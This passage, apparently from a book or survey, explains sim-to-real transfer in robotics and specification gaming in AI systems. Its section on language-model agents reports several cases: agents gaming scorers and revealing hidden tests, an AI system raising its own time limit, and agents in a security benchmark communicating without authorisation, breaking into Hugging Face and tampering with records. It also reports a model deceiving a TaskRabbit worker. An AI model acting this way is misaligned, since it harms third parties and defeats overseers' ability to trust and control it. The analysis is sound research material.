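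The designer must also decide which parameters to vary. The mass of an idealised rolling ball does not affect its motion, but the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it. Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible simulators. Ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million combinations.

An *adaptive* policy uses its recent history to infer the current conditions, so it can behave differently in each of these simulators. If a leg moves more slowly than usual after the same command, the robot is probably carrying a load, and the policy can push harder. This could weaken the protection against exploits, because a policy that can identify which simulator it is in might use a trick only where the trick works, in which case $L$ is close to zero.

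OpenAI's work with a robotic hand made the method famous. In 2018 the hand turned a cube between its fingers, and in 2019 it worked on a Rubik's cube. For the second task, the training program automatically widened the range of each parameter whenever the policy did well enough within the current range. *Physical AI* reports that in ten trials, the hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and twice on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. A separate program worked out which faces to turn, the cube contained sensors, and training took months.

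### A rule for when to stop training

Simulation optimization bias shrinks as the number of simulators grows, but a designer still has to decide how many are enough. In their 2019 study, Muratore and colleagues turned the question into a stopping rule, as part of a method called SPOTA:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, take a copy of the candidate and train it further on that set. These copies are the reference policies.
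3. On every simulator $\xi_i$ in a reference policy's set, run both policies from the same starting positions with the same sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does:
$$\hat G_i = \hat J(\theta_{\text{ref}}, \xi_i) - \hat J(\theta_{\text{cand}}, \xi_i).$$
4. Average these differences and calculate an upper confidence limit for the average. Stop if the limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

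Each reference policy has an advantage over the candidate because it was trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If it performs only slightly better, the candidate can't have depended much on the particular simulators it was trained on. Sometimes the candidate performs better than the reference, because training doesn't always find the best policy. The method then searches for a stronger reference and, if there is none, counts the difference as zero.

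Most of the computation goes into the comparison. When ten reference policies each train on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the simulated experience trains the policy that the robot will use.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines. The *ball-balancer* tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the *cart-pole* moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times for four seconds on the ball-balancer, five times from each of eight starting positions, and ten times for eight seconds on the cart-pole. They compared SPOTA with ordinary training in a single simulator and with EPOpt, which also randomizes but concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst.

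Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in every run on the cart-pole and in all but two on the ball-balancer. Policies from both randomized methods transferred in most cases. This is strong evidence for randomizing, at least on these two machines, but it doesn't show that the stopping rule helps, because EPOpt's policies also transferred without it.

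All the policies had trained with noisy sensors, so sensor noise alone was not enough to prevent the failures. These may not have been exploits. The researchers suggest that the ball-balancer's real friction may have differed from the simulated value, and the single-simulator policy was sensitive to friction.

### Measuring the machine

Instead of preparing a policy for every possible friction, engineers can measure the friction of the robot they have. *System identification* means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces recordings of the real machine. In its fullest form it uses Bayes' rule,

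$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\,p(\xi),$$

where $p(\xi)$ describes what the engineers believed about the parameters beforehand, for example from data sheets, and $p(D \mid \xi)$ is the probability of the recordings $D$ if the parameters were $\xi$. The result is a range of plausible values, which can also serve as the range for domain randomization.

System identification removes an exploit by correcting the simulator error behind it, so it works only if the recordings reveal that error. A robot that never lets an object slip produces no data on sliding friction. Errors in two parameters can also cancel out. A joint with twice the motor strength and twice the inertia accelerates exactly as before, so recordings of free movement look the same for both joints. Pressing against a fixed surface would reveal the difference, because the stronger motor presses twice as hard. *Physical AI*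 therefore recommends experiments that provoke the effect being measured, such as fast reversals for motor response and loaded lifts for inertia.

Where the simulator's equations are inadequate, a network can learn the correction. A *learned actuator model* takes the recent commands and positions of a joint and predicts the torque that the real motor will deliver, accounting for the motor's lag and friction. If the simulator uses this torque, a policy can no longer exploit motors that respond instantly.

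The ASAP method applies a similar idea to a whole humanoid. The real robot first runs a policy trained in simulation while a program records its motion. A network then learns to adjust the actions inside the simulator until the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The policy trains further in this corrected simulator. According to *Physical AI*, ASAP tracked agile movements more accurately than system identification, domain randomization or a learned correction to the simulated physics in tests that included a real Unitree G1.

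Learned corrections to a simulator can fit the recordings for the wrong reason. If the data cover only slow walking, a network may compensate for a badly calibrated sensor by changing the simulated motors, and the result will be wrong at other speeds. A simulator fitted to one policy can also stay wrong in states that policy never reaches, and the next policy trained in it might learn to exploit those errors.

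Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot make up for a mechanism that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical robot whose hand stalls when it pulls open a kitchen drawer, although the simulated drawer opens easily. Measurements with a force sensor reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that are missing from the simulator. The engineers have to add both before they can fit the strength of each. They then have to test the new policy on other drawers, because testing it only on the drawer they measured can't show whether the repair generalises.

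### Excluding violent movement

Many of the exploits in physics engines depended on movements that no engineer would want, such as twitching, vibrating or striking body parts together. Designers can make these expensive without knowing which bug they would trigger. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes it as common practice to penalise large actions and abrupt changes between them, for example with

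$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda_1\|a_t\|^2 - \lambda_2\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. Squaring makes the last term very selective. If a walking robot changes its action by 0.1 per step and a vibrating one by 2, the vibrating robot pays 400 times as much.

A penalty deters an exploit only if it is larger than the reward the exploit brings. If one sharp movement triggers a bug that throws a robot across the room, the reward may outweigh the single large penalty for that movement. For this reason, some researchers build smoothness into the training algorithm instead of the reward. The survey reports that this worked better than reward penalties on a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), and that another group had similar results with humanoids.

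Examples of good motion, like the reference movements behind Liu and colleagues' style reward, restrict the policy further. A gait that gained speed by vibrating would have lost most of that reward, even if nobody had anticipated it. But the examples constrain only how the robot moves, so a robot that moves its legs normally can still benefit from a simulated floor with too much grip.

### Testing controllers during the search

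The methods so far try to prevent exploits without running each candidate on the robot. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's *transferability approach* (2013) uses the robot during the search. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the approach learns a function that scores how well the simulation matches reality for each solution. The search then looks for controllers that do well on both simulated performance and predicted transferability.

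Suppose that a robot has tried a few gaits and the learned function predicts the size of the reality gap for the others:

| Gait | Simulated speed | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| B | 0.40 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| C | 0.35 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

An ordinary search would keep only A. A search with two objectives would keep A and B as different compromises and discard C, because B is both faster than C and more likely to transfer. The designer would then probably choose B, which has a predicted real speed of 0.35 metres per second.

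This works against exploits because one failed trial also counts against similar gaits that the robot hasn't tried, and nobody needs to know what is wrong with the simulator. But the prediction depends on how the program measures similarity. If it compares gaits by how long each foot touches the ground, and the real problem is a delay in the motors, two gaits may score as similar and transfer very differently. The approach also favours behaviour that the simulator predicts well, so it may discard a good gait because the simulator models it badly.

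### What transfers now

Walking has made the most progress. *Physical AI* says that walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and learned actuator models, now "routinely transfer" to legged robots without further training. In one study it cites, a policy trained on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies also controlled two real robots it had not trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged H1. Routine transfer still depends on preparation, and Agility Robotics, for example, spent six months finding out why its Digit robot slipped.

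Fast flight also transfers under favourable conditions, as it did for Song and colleagues' racing drone. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* lists fast flight among the areas where simulating thousands of robots at once led to breakthroughs. A standard model of propellers becomes inaccurate at high speed, so another group trained a network on the forces and torques that the model leaves out. Cameras make transfer harder but don't prevent it. Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a drone in computer-generated hallways with random appearances, and it then flew through real ones using single images. Turbulence is still a problem because tiny differences in the air can grow into large ones, which simplified models don't capture. Success on a racetrack with known gates is therefore weak evidence that a drone can fly between buildings in a gusty wind.

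Manipulation is harder because contact, soft materials and vision all differ between simulation and the real world. The best results come from tasks that depend mainly on shape. GraspVLA, a robot model that learned from a billion frames of simulated grasping, can grasp real objects without further training. *Physical AI* also describes a robot model, pretrained entirely in simulation on 630,000 attempts, that matched a model of the same design trained largely on data from real robots. For tasks that depend on friction or deformation, the simulator's calibration limits the quality of the simulated data.

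Many teams train on simulated and real data together. In one study, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. In another, on pushing objects across a table, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the team also collected more real data. Accurate physics mattered more in that study than realistic images.

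"Zero-shot" transfer usually means that the policy received no further training on the real robot. The team may still have used that robot to measure friction, rebuild the scene or choose between several versions of the policy. Choosing a version by its results in real trials creates the same bias as choosing by simulated scores, so *Physical AI* warns that these trials can't also serve as the final test.

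Simulation can replace only part of that final test. A method called SureSim runs a policy in many simulated trials and corrects the average with a few pairs of matching real and simulated trials. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j^{\text{real}} - y_j^{\text{sim}}\right),$$

where $y$ is the result of a trial, $N$ is large and $n$ is small. It needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone for a similar degree of certainty. The correction is valid only for the policies and conditions in the paired trials, so a new policy that exploits the simulator would need new pairs.

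### What the remedies cost

Domain randomization can make a policy timid. Suppose that a walking robot scores its speed if it stays upright and zero if it falls, and that it falls above some limit that depends on the floor. The real limit is 1 metre per second. If the simulated limits are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a policy that can't sense the floor walks at speed $v$ and scores on average

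$$v\,(1.5 - v)$$

for speeds in that range. The best choice is 0.75 metres per second, a quarter below what the real robot could do. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, the best choice rises to 0.9. In Muratore and colleagues' simulated tests, EPOpt showed a similar effect, giving up some performance under normal conditions to do better under difficult ones such as low friction.

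Wide parameter ranges don't guarantee that the policy trains on anything close to the real robot. If there are ten independent parameters, and a value counts as close when it falls in the fifth of the range around the true one, all ten are close in only about one simulator in ten million. The policy may still cope, since it can generalise from the other simulators. But *Physical AI* concludes that moderate variation around a well-chosen value often helps more than a single estimate, and that very broad ranges make the policy cautious without fixing the failures that occur in use.

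Randomization can't prepare a policy for an effect that is missing from every simulator. An exploit that relies on the effect being absent works in all of them, so $p$ is 1 and the policy always gains from using it. The cart-pole trials show a milder form of the problem. Every policy, including those trained with randomization, had a larger reality gap on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to unmodelled effects between the rail and the cart's gear, which was plastic and badly worn.

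All these methods may also remove good solutions. A leg with a spring can save energy by bouncing at its natural frequency, but only with a gait tuned to that spring. If the simulated stiffness varies by 30%, that gait fails in most of the simulations and the learning system abandons it, even though the real spring hardly changes. Similarly, rewarding a familiar style of movement would have excluded the elbow-walking gait of the simulated robot in Cully and colleagues' work.

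### When realism gets in the way

In the position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* (June 2026), Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues argue that efforts to make simulation match reality can stop a policy from learning. The paper is based on work with Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, where three of the four authors work.

Matching a simulator to a robot takes so much work that a company can rarely do it twice. The company therefore stays with one simulator, even if another would be better for learning, and its engineers can try only the ideas that simulator can handle.

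The other part concerns size. Early in training, a policy explores by choosing random target positions for its joints. In a light robot, this produces a fast stutter that soon turns into small steps, from which the policy learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs stiffer control to hold itself up against gravity. If an engineer enlarges a robot by a factor $c$ in every direction, its mass grows with $c^3$ and the required stiffness $K_p$ with mass times length, but the maximum torque $\tau_{\max}$ of its motors grows only with their volume:

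$$K_p \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3, \qquad \frac{K_p}{\tau_{\max}} \propto c.$$

In a robot 1.5 times as large, the same random error in a joint's target uses 1.5 times the share of the available torque. The motors keep reaching their limits, and the policy learns little from its random movements. Lower stiffness would make learning easier, but the policy would transfer badly to the real robot.

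Morgenstein and colleagues propose training in two simulators. A policy first learns to walk in an easy one, with soft control and no joint friction, delay or torque limits, while a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in an accurate simulator, where it earns reward for matching the predicted poses with realistic motors. It copies only the movement from the first simulator and learns different motor commands. The team ran this policy on the real Apollo robot without further training.

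An easy simulator makes exploits more likely, because a robot with unlimited torque can do many things that Apollo can't. The second stage should catch these, since a policy in the accurate simulator gets little reward for attempting an impossible movement. It can't catch errors that the accurate simulator also contains. And if the first policy has learned a useless way of walking, the second has a poor example to copy.

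The evidence for the proposal is thin. The paper describes one robot, gives no success rates, and doesn't compare the policy with one trained only in the realistic simulator. The scaling argument is plausible for large humanoids, but it doesn't apply to small robots, which already learn well in realistic simulators. The method also leaves realistic simulation until the second stage, but building that simulator still requires careful system identification.

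*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most accurate simulator need not produce the best policy. Suppose the fastest the walking robot can go without falling is 0.8 metres per second on half of all floors and 1.2 on the other half, but the simulator can have only one limit. The limit with the smallest average squared error is 1.0. A policy trained with it walks at 1.0 and falls on half the floors, so its average score is 0.5. A limit of 0.8 is less accurate, but a policy trained with it scores 0.8 on every floor.

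Anand and colleagues therefore adjust the simulator's parameters to raise the resulting policy's real-world score, instead of fitting them to recordings. So far they have shown this only on simple simulated examples, where a second simulation stands in for the real world. On a robot, each adjustment would require real trials, and the resulting simulator might suit one task but give misleading results on another.

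## Language-model agents in simulated tasks

*Language models* learn to predict text from human writing. Developers now train them further by reinforcement learning in simulators where they repair programs or operate computers. An *agent* built on a language model reads a task, then repeatedly writes a command and reads the result until it submits an answer. Its *task environment* supplies the task, a computer to work on and an automatic scorer. In a coding task, the scorer might run a set of tests on the agent's program and award 1 point if they all pass.

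The agent usually works in a *sandbox*, a virtual computer that should not be able to affect anything outside it. A sandbox runs much of the same software as ordinary servers, so a trick that defeats its security may well work on other computers too, whereas the real world doesn't share a physics engine's bugs.

### What the learner knows before training

A language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge of programming, tests and often what the user wants. It can usually explain, for example, that a sorted list has to contain the same numbers as the original. GenProg, the repair program whose sorting routine returned an empty list, had no information about what sorting is for.

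This weakens the claim that a learned policy knows only what works in training. One premise of that claim was that intentions that never change the score leave no trace in the policy. They can leave a trace in a language model, because people described similar intentions in the text it learned from. Reinforcement learning itself still follows the score, though. Suppose that a model has two ways of approaching a task: doing the work, with an average score of $r_W$, and exploiting the scorer, with an average score of $r_E$. It chooses the exploit with probability $p$. If training adjusts $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the expected score $J$ changes at the rate

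$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_E - r_W).$$

As before, the user's wishes count only if they affect the scores, so the model's knowledge matters mainly through the starting value of $p$, which it can raise or lower. Human writing contains many examples of people doing a job properly, but also explanations of how tests work and how people get around them. If a random search tries an exploit once in a million attempts and a language model tries it once in a thousand, the first push towards the exploit is about a thousand times as strong for the language model. On an impossible task, $r_W$ is zero, so training favours any exploit that ever succeeds.

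A model that cheats may not know what the designers intended, or it may know and not act on it. "Know" can mean, in practical terms, that the model can state what the user wants and that different instructions make it act accordingly without further training. The right fix depends on which explanation applies. Explaining the task better helps a model that lacks the information, but a model that already has it needs different instructions, different rewards or a scorer that is harder to exploit.

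### Old failures in new learners

Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" the older kinds of failure. Their best example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress to reward a separate game-playing agent. The agent succeeded in 40% of games, far more than earlier methods. But when the researchers watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made it hallucinate, so monsters changed appearance at every step. The scorer checked only appearance, so the agent succeeded when a monster beside it eventually looked like the Oracle.

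Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped the agent explore deeply enough to find a part of the game that agents rarely reach.

A Minecraft experiment suggests that human knowledge can steer a learner away from an exploit as well as towards one. OpenAI trained a network to imitate videos of human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning. By closing a menu at the right moment, the agent could get a crafting table to appear in its inventory without crafting one. The table was useless but still earned the reward. A network trained on a wide range of videos learned to do this, but one trained only on the opening minutes of games did not. The researchers attribute this to the second network's already strong tendency to make real tables.

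Language models that write programs can find especially many exploits, because the scorer has to run whatever they write. Google DeepMind's FunSearch asks a language model for programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that altered their own inputs or returned the wrong kind of number. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match, much like the GenProg program that deleted the file of correct answers.

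If another model does the scoring, the search can exploit that model's mistakes. A system called ACES aimed to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. It used one language model to write the puzzles and another to label the skills each required. In one experiment, the first model began its code with comments naming impressive skills that the puzzle didn't involve, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The collection looked diverse but was mostly simple, irrelevant code. Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying. It could also be that the first model mentioned the skills because the prompt asked for them, and the system kept any puzzle labelled with a combination it lacked. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labeller.

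The Rainbow Teaming project searched for prompts that would make a language model produce unsafe answers. It also found strange prompts for which the scoring model misclassified safe answers as unsafe. Switching to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring each one made the search less prone to this error.

Optimisation can also override much of what a model learned from human writing. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a model too hard against another model that scored how positive a text was. The original model could write many kinds of story, but after this training every prompt they tried, all of them from fiction, led to a wedding party, because that kind of story scored best. Usually the story drifted there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

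The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had a two-hour limit on each run of its code. When an experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the program start itself repeatedly until it crashed. The researchers found both changes easy to spot.

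These cases show that knowledge of human goals doesn't prevent exploits. They are weaker evidence that this knowledge makes exploits more common, because nobody compared how often exploits occurred on the same tasks with and without it.

### How cheating distorts a measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

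In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. It counted as cheating any behaviour that improved the result by exploiting bugs in the environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. Some of the model's submissions, for instance, contained code to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

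| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than a day. Discarding the cheating leaves three successes in six attempts, or 50%, and a horizon of exactly a day.

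None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task legitimately. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating biases the estimate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, and it left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

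METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, though it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. By the same reasoning, a later model that appears to cheat much less could be more worrying. It may really cheat less, or training may have removed only the cheating that monitors can detect. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, show that selection can remove only the behaviour a test detects, even when the organisms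 don't understand the test.

A language model can recognise a test in a more general way. Anthropic, another AI company, tested its model Claude 3 Opus by hiding a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming and start-ups. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. This wasn't an exploit, because the model gained nothing from the remark. Ofria could remove his organisms' cue by changing the inputs, but a tester may not know which details make a scenario look artificial to a language model.

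### Tests that reached real systems

A simulated robot that exploits a bug can't hurt anyone while it stays in the simulator, but tests of language-model agents sometimes deliberately involve the outside world. In an early safety test, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by claiming to have a vision impairment. As Dharna and colleagues explain, researchers had suggested hiring someone and passed the messages back and forth. The false excuse came from the model, but press reports made the whole plan sound like the model's own.

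In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to real systems while the company was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a specified security flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents meant to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the main attack.

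METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

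Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents found a general way to work out the secret strings. OpenAI's scorer checked only the string, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool the check they expected. The attack earned them no points.

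Working out the string was an ordinary objective loophole. The attack doesn't fit that definition because it didn't score well. The agents also couldn't have learned to attack from their scores during these runs, because they were being tested, not trained. They acted on an incorrect description of their scorer that they had inferred from what they read.

### Did the agents know?

METR read the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes before it acts, and found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Their instructions had also told them to use only the specified flaw. Fortune (2026) had suggested earlier, a few weeks after the attack, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may still be right that damage wasn't the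 aim.

One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." This is a very direct example of a model stating what was intended and not acting on it. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in.

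Dharna and colleagues say it is an open question whether chains of thought can be trusted, since a network can compute things that never appear in its text. But here the text counts against the agents, so it is harder to dismiss than text that excused them.

OpenAI also repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the instructions caused much of this drop, the model could already distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and needed only a different prompt. But the software may also have contributed, and OpenAI's summary doesn't separate the two effects.

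### What the developers blame

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. In one training task, an agent copied the original program it was supposed to recreate. It considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

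If this explanation is right, the models learned what worked in training, and the habit carried over to a test where it brought no reward. The evidence is suggestive but comes from OpenAI's own review after the event. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed", and it reports no comparison with a model trained without the rewarded cheating. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

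METR's inquiry had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators spent six days on site and received over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the analysis was misleading. The agents had also tampered with some of the records. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary that the tampering he saw consisted of small, obvious tests, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

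OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. Its monitoring of chains of thought did not cover these tests, and OpenAI estimates that if it had, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

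People also disagree about how much to infer from the agents' behaviour. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. A reader replied that the problem may be simpler, because communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful to a system that tries very hard to complete a task. That explanation fits the agents' focus on the scorer, but it doesn't make the attack less serious for Hugging Face.

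### A simulator with the door left open

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its security tests and found that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who checked a few hundred runs would probably have seen none of them.

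The models had received an exercise in breaking into computers and had been told, incorrectly, that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, not deliberate attempts to escape. At first, the models may simply have been doing what the exercise asked, but that defence weakens once there are signs that the targets are real. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models each behaved differently at that point.

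Better isolation addresses both OpenAI's problem, where agents broke through a barrier, and Anthropic's, where the barrier was missing, but it doesn't change the agents' tendency to cheat. OpenAI therefore also plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely. In the formula for the two strategies, this reward lets the model score honestly on an impossible task.

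The new reward could create its own loophole. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and declaring a task impossible earns half a point, even if the task is solvable. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a difficult task then scores more on average by declaring it impossible. To prevent this, the scorer has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, which ExploitGym could do only approximately.

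## When an unexpected solution is a strength

The kind of search that produces unwanted behaviour has also produced controllers, designs and game strategies better than anything people had come up with. Many of them look just as strange as the unwanted results, such as OpenAI's agents attacking a real company or Cheney's soft robots vibrating across a simulated floor by sinking into it.

### Robots that loop towards a lamp

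In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved light-seeking controllers in trials on eight real robots rather than in a simulator. Each robot was 12 centimetres across, with two wheels, two light sensors and a body made from a plastic food container. The robots drove around a pen with a lamp in the middle. When one reached the lamp, a built-in routine sent it to a random place at the edge to start again.

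The controller is a tiny neural network. Its input $b$ is 1 if the left sensor receives more light and 0 otherwise. Four whole numbers between −8 and 7 turn this into the speeds of the two wheels:

$$v_{\text{left}} = w_1 + w_2 b, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = w_3 + w_4 b.$$

So a robot has only two movements, one for each value of $b$, and there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers.

The robots ran the evolution themselves, without a central computer. Each robot had an energy score that rose when the robot reached the lamp. Robots with high scores frequently broadcast one of their four numbers, sometimes changed by 1, to any robot within a few centimetres. Robots with low scores usually accepted the number.

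For comparison, the researchers also chose the four numbers by hand, following a classic design by Valentino Braitenberg. This robot curves left when the left sensor is brighter and right when the right one is, so it weaves towards the lamp. Many of the evolved robots instead always turned in the same direction and changed only how tightly they turned. A half-turn of radius $r_1$ followed by a half-turn of radius $r_2$ moves a robot by $2|r_1 - r_2|$, so its loops drift across the pen and, with the right timing, towards the lamp.

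The evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones. Watson and colleagues give a probability of 0.935 that the evolved robots were really better, based on six runs of each kind. This is suggestive but just short of the usual 95% standard. Some evolved robots also used other movements, such as reversing in short arcs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loops.

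### Why loops were common and why they worked

Watson and colleagues suggest that looping controllers may take up more of the search space, and Lehman and colleagues later report this as a finding. A rough check is possible because the direction of a turn depends only on which wheel is faster. Of the 65,536 controllers, 6,580 (10%) turn towards the brighter side, whether that is the left or the right, as Braitenberg's design does. About 70% turn in the same direction whichever side is brighter. Many of these never get near the lamp, but a search will still find loops far more easily than swaggers.

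The best-supported explanation for why loops performed well, and were not just common, is that looping robots could drive faster than those with the hand-designed controller. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a fast robot with the hand-designed controller often drove too far before it detected that the lamp was now on its other side, and sometimes it missed the lamp altogether. The researchers therefore had to run it below the motors' top speed. A late reaction presumably did less harm to a looping robot, which would soon come round again anyway.

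Watson and colleagues also suggested that looping might help the robots cope better with walls and with small differences between their hardware, but they had not tested this in 2002. Lehman and colleagues say that the spinning robots were more robust to hardware differences and got stuck in corners less often, but they give no figures.

The evolved robots ran their trials with slow sensors. A straight path would be better for a robot that could react instantly.

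### Walking on elbows

Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest simulated gait for every combination of foot contacts, including one in which no foot touches the ground. The team expected to find no gait for that case. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air.

Neither paper reports a test of this gait on the real robot. That robot measures its speed with a depth camera on top of its body, so walking upside down would at least have ruined the measurement. It is therefore still unclear whether the elbow gait works outside simulation. But a search that finds gaits people think impossible can be useful when a robot has lost a leg and its usual gaits no longer work.

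Building new gaits from stored ones, as MAP-Elites does, also worked much better than trying gaits at random. Cully and colleagues gave each method 20 million simulated trials. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 slots, and its fastest gait reached 0.40 metres per second. Random sampling filled about 8,600 slots, and its fastest gait reached 0.21 metres per second.

### Recovering from damage

When the real robot's performance drops, it searches this collection for a gait that still works:

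1. It uses the simulated speeds as its first predictions.
2. It tries the most promising gait for five seconds and measures the real speed.
3. It corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It repeats this until a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed it now predicts for any gait.

Suppose that the robot first tries gait $\chi$, which has a simulated speed of $P(\chi)$ and a real speed of $p$. The new prediction for another gait $x$ is

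$$\mu(x) = P(x) + \frac{k(x,\chi)}{1+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(p - P(\chi)\bigr),$$

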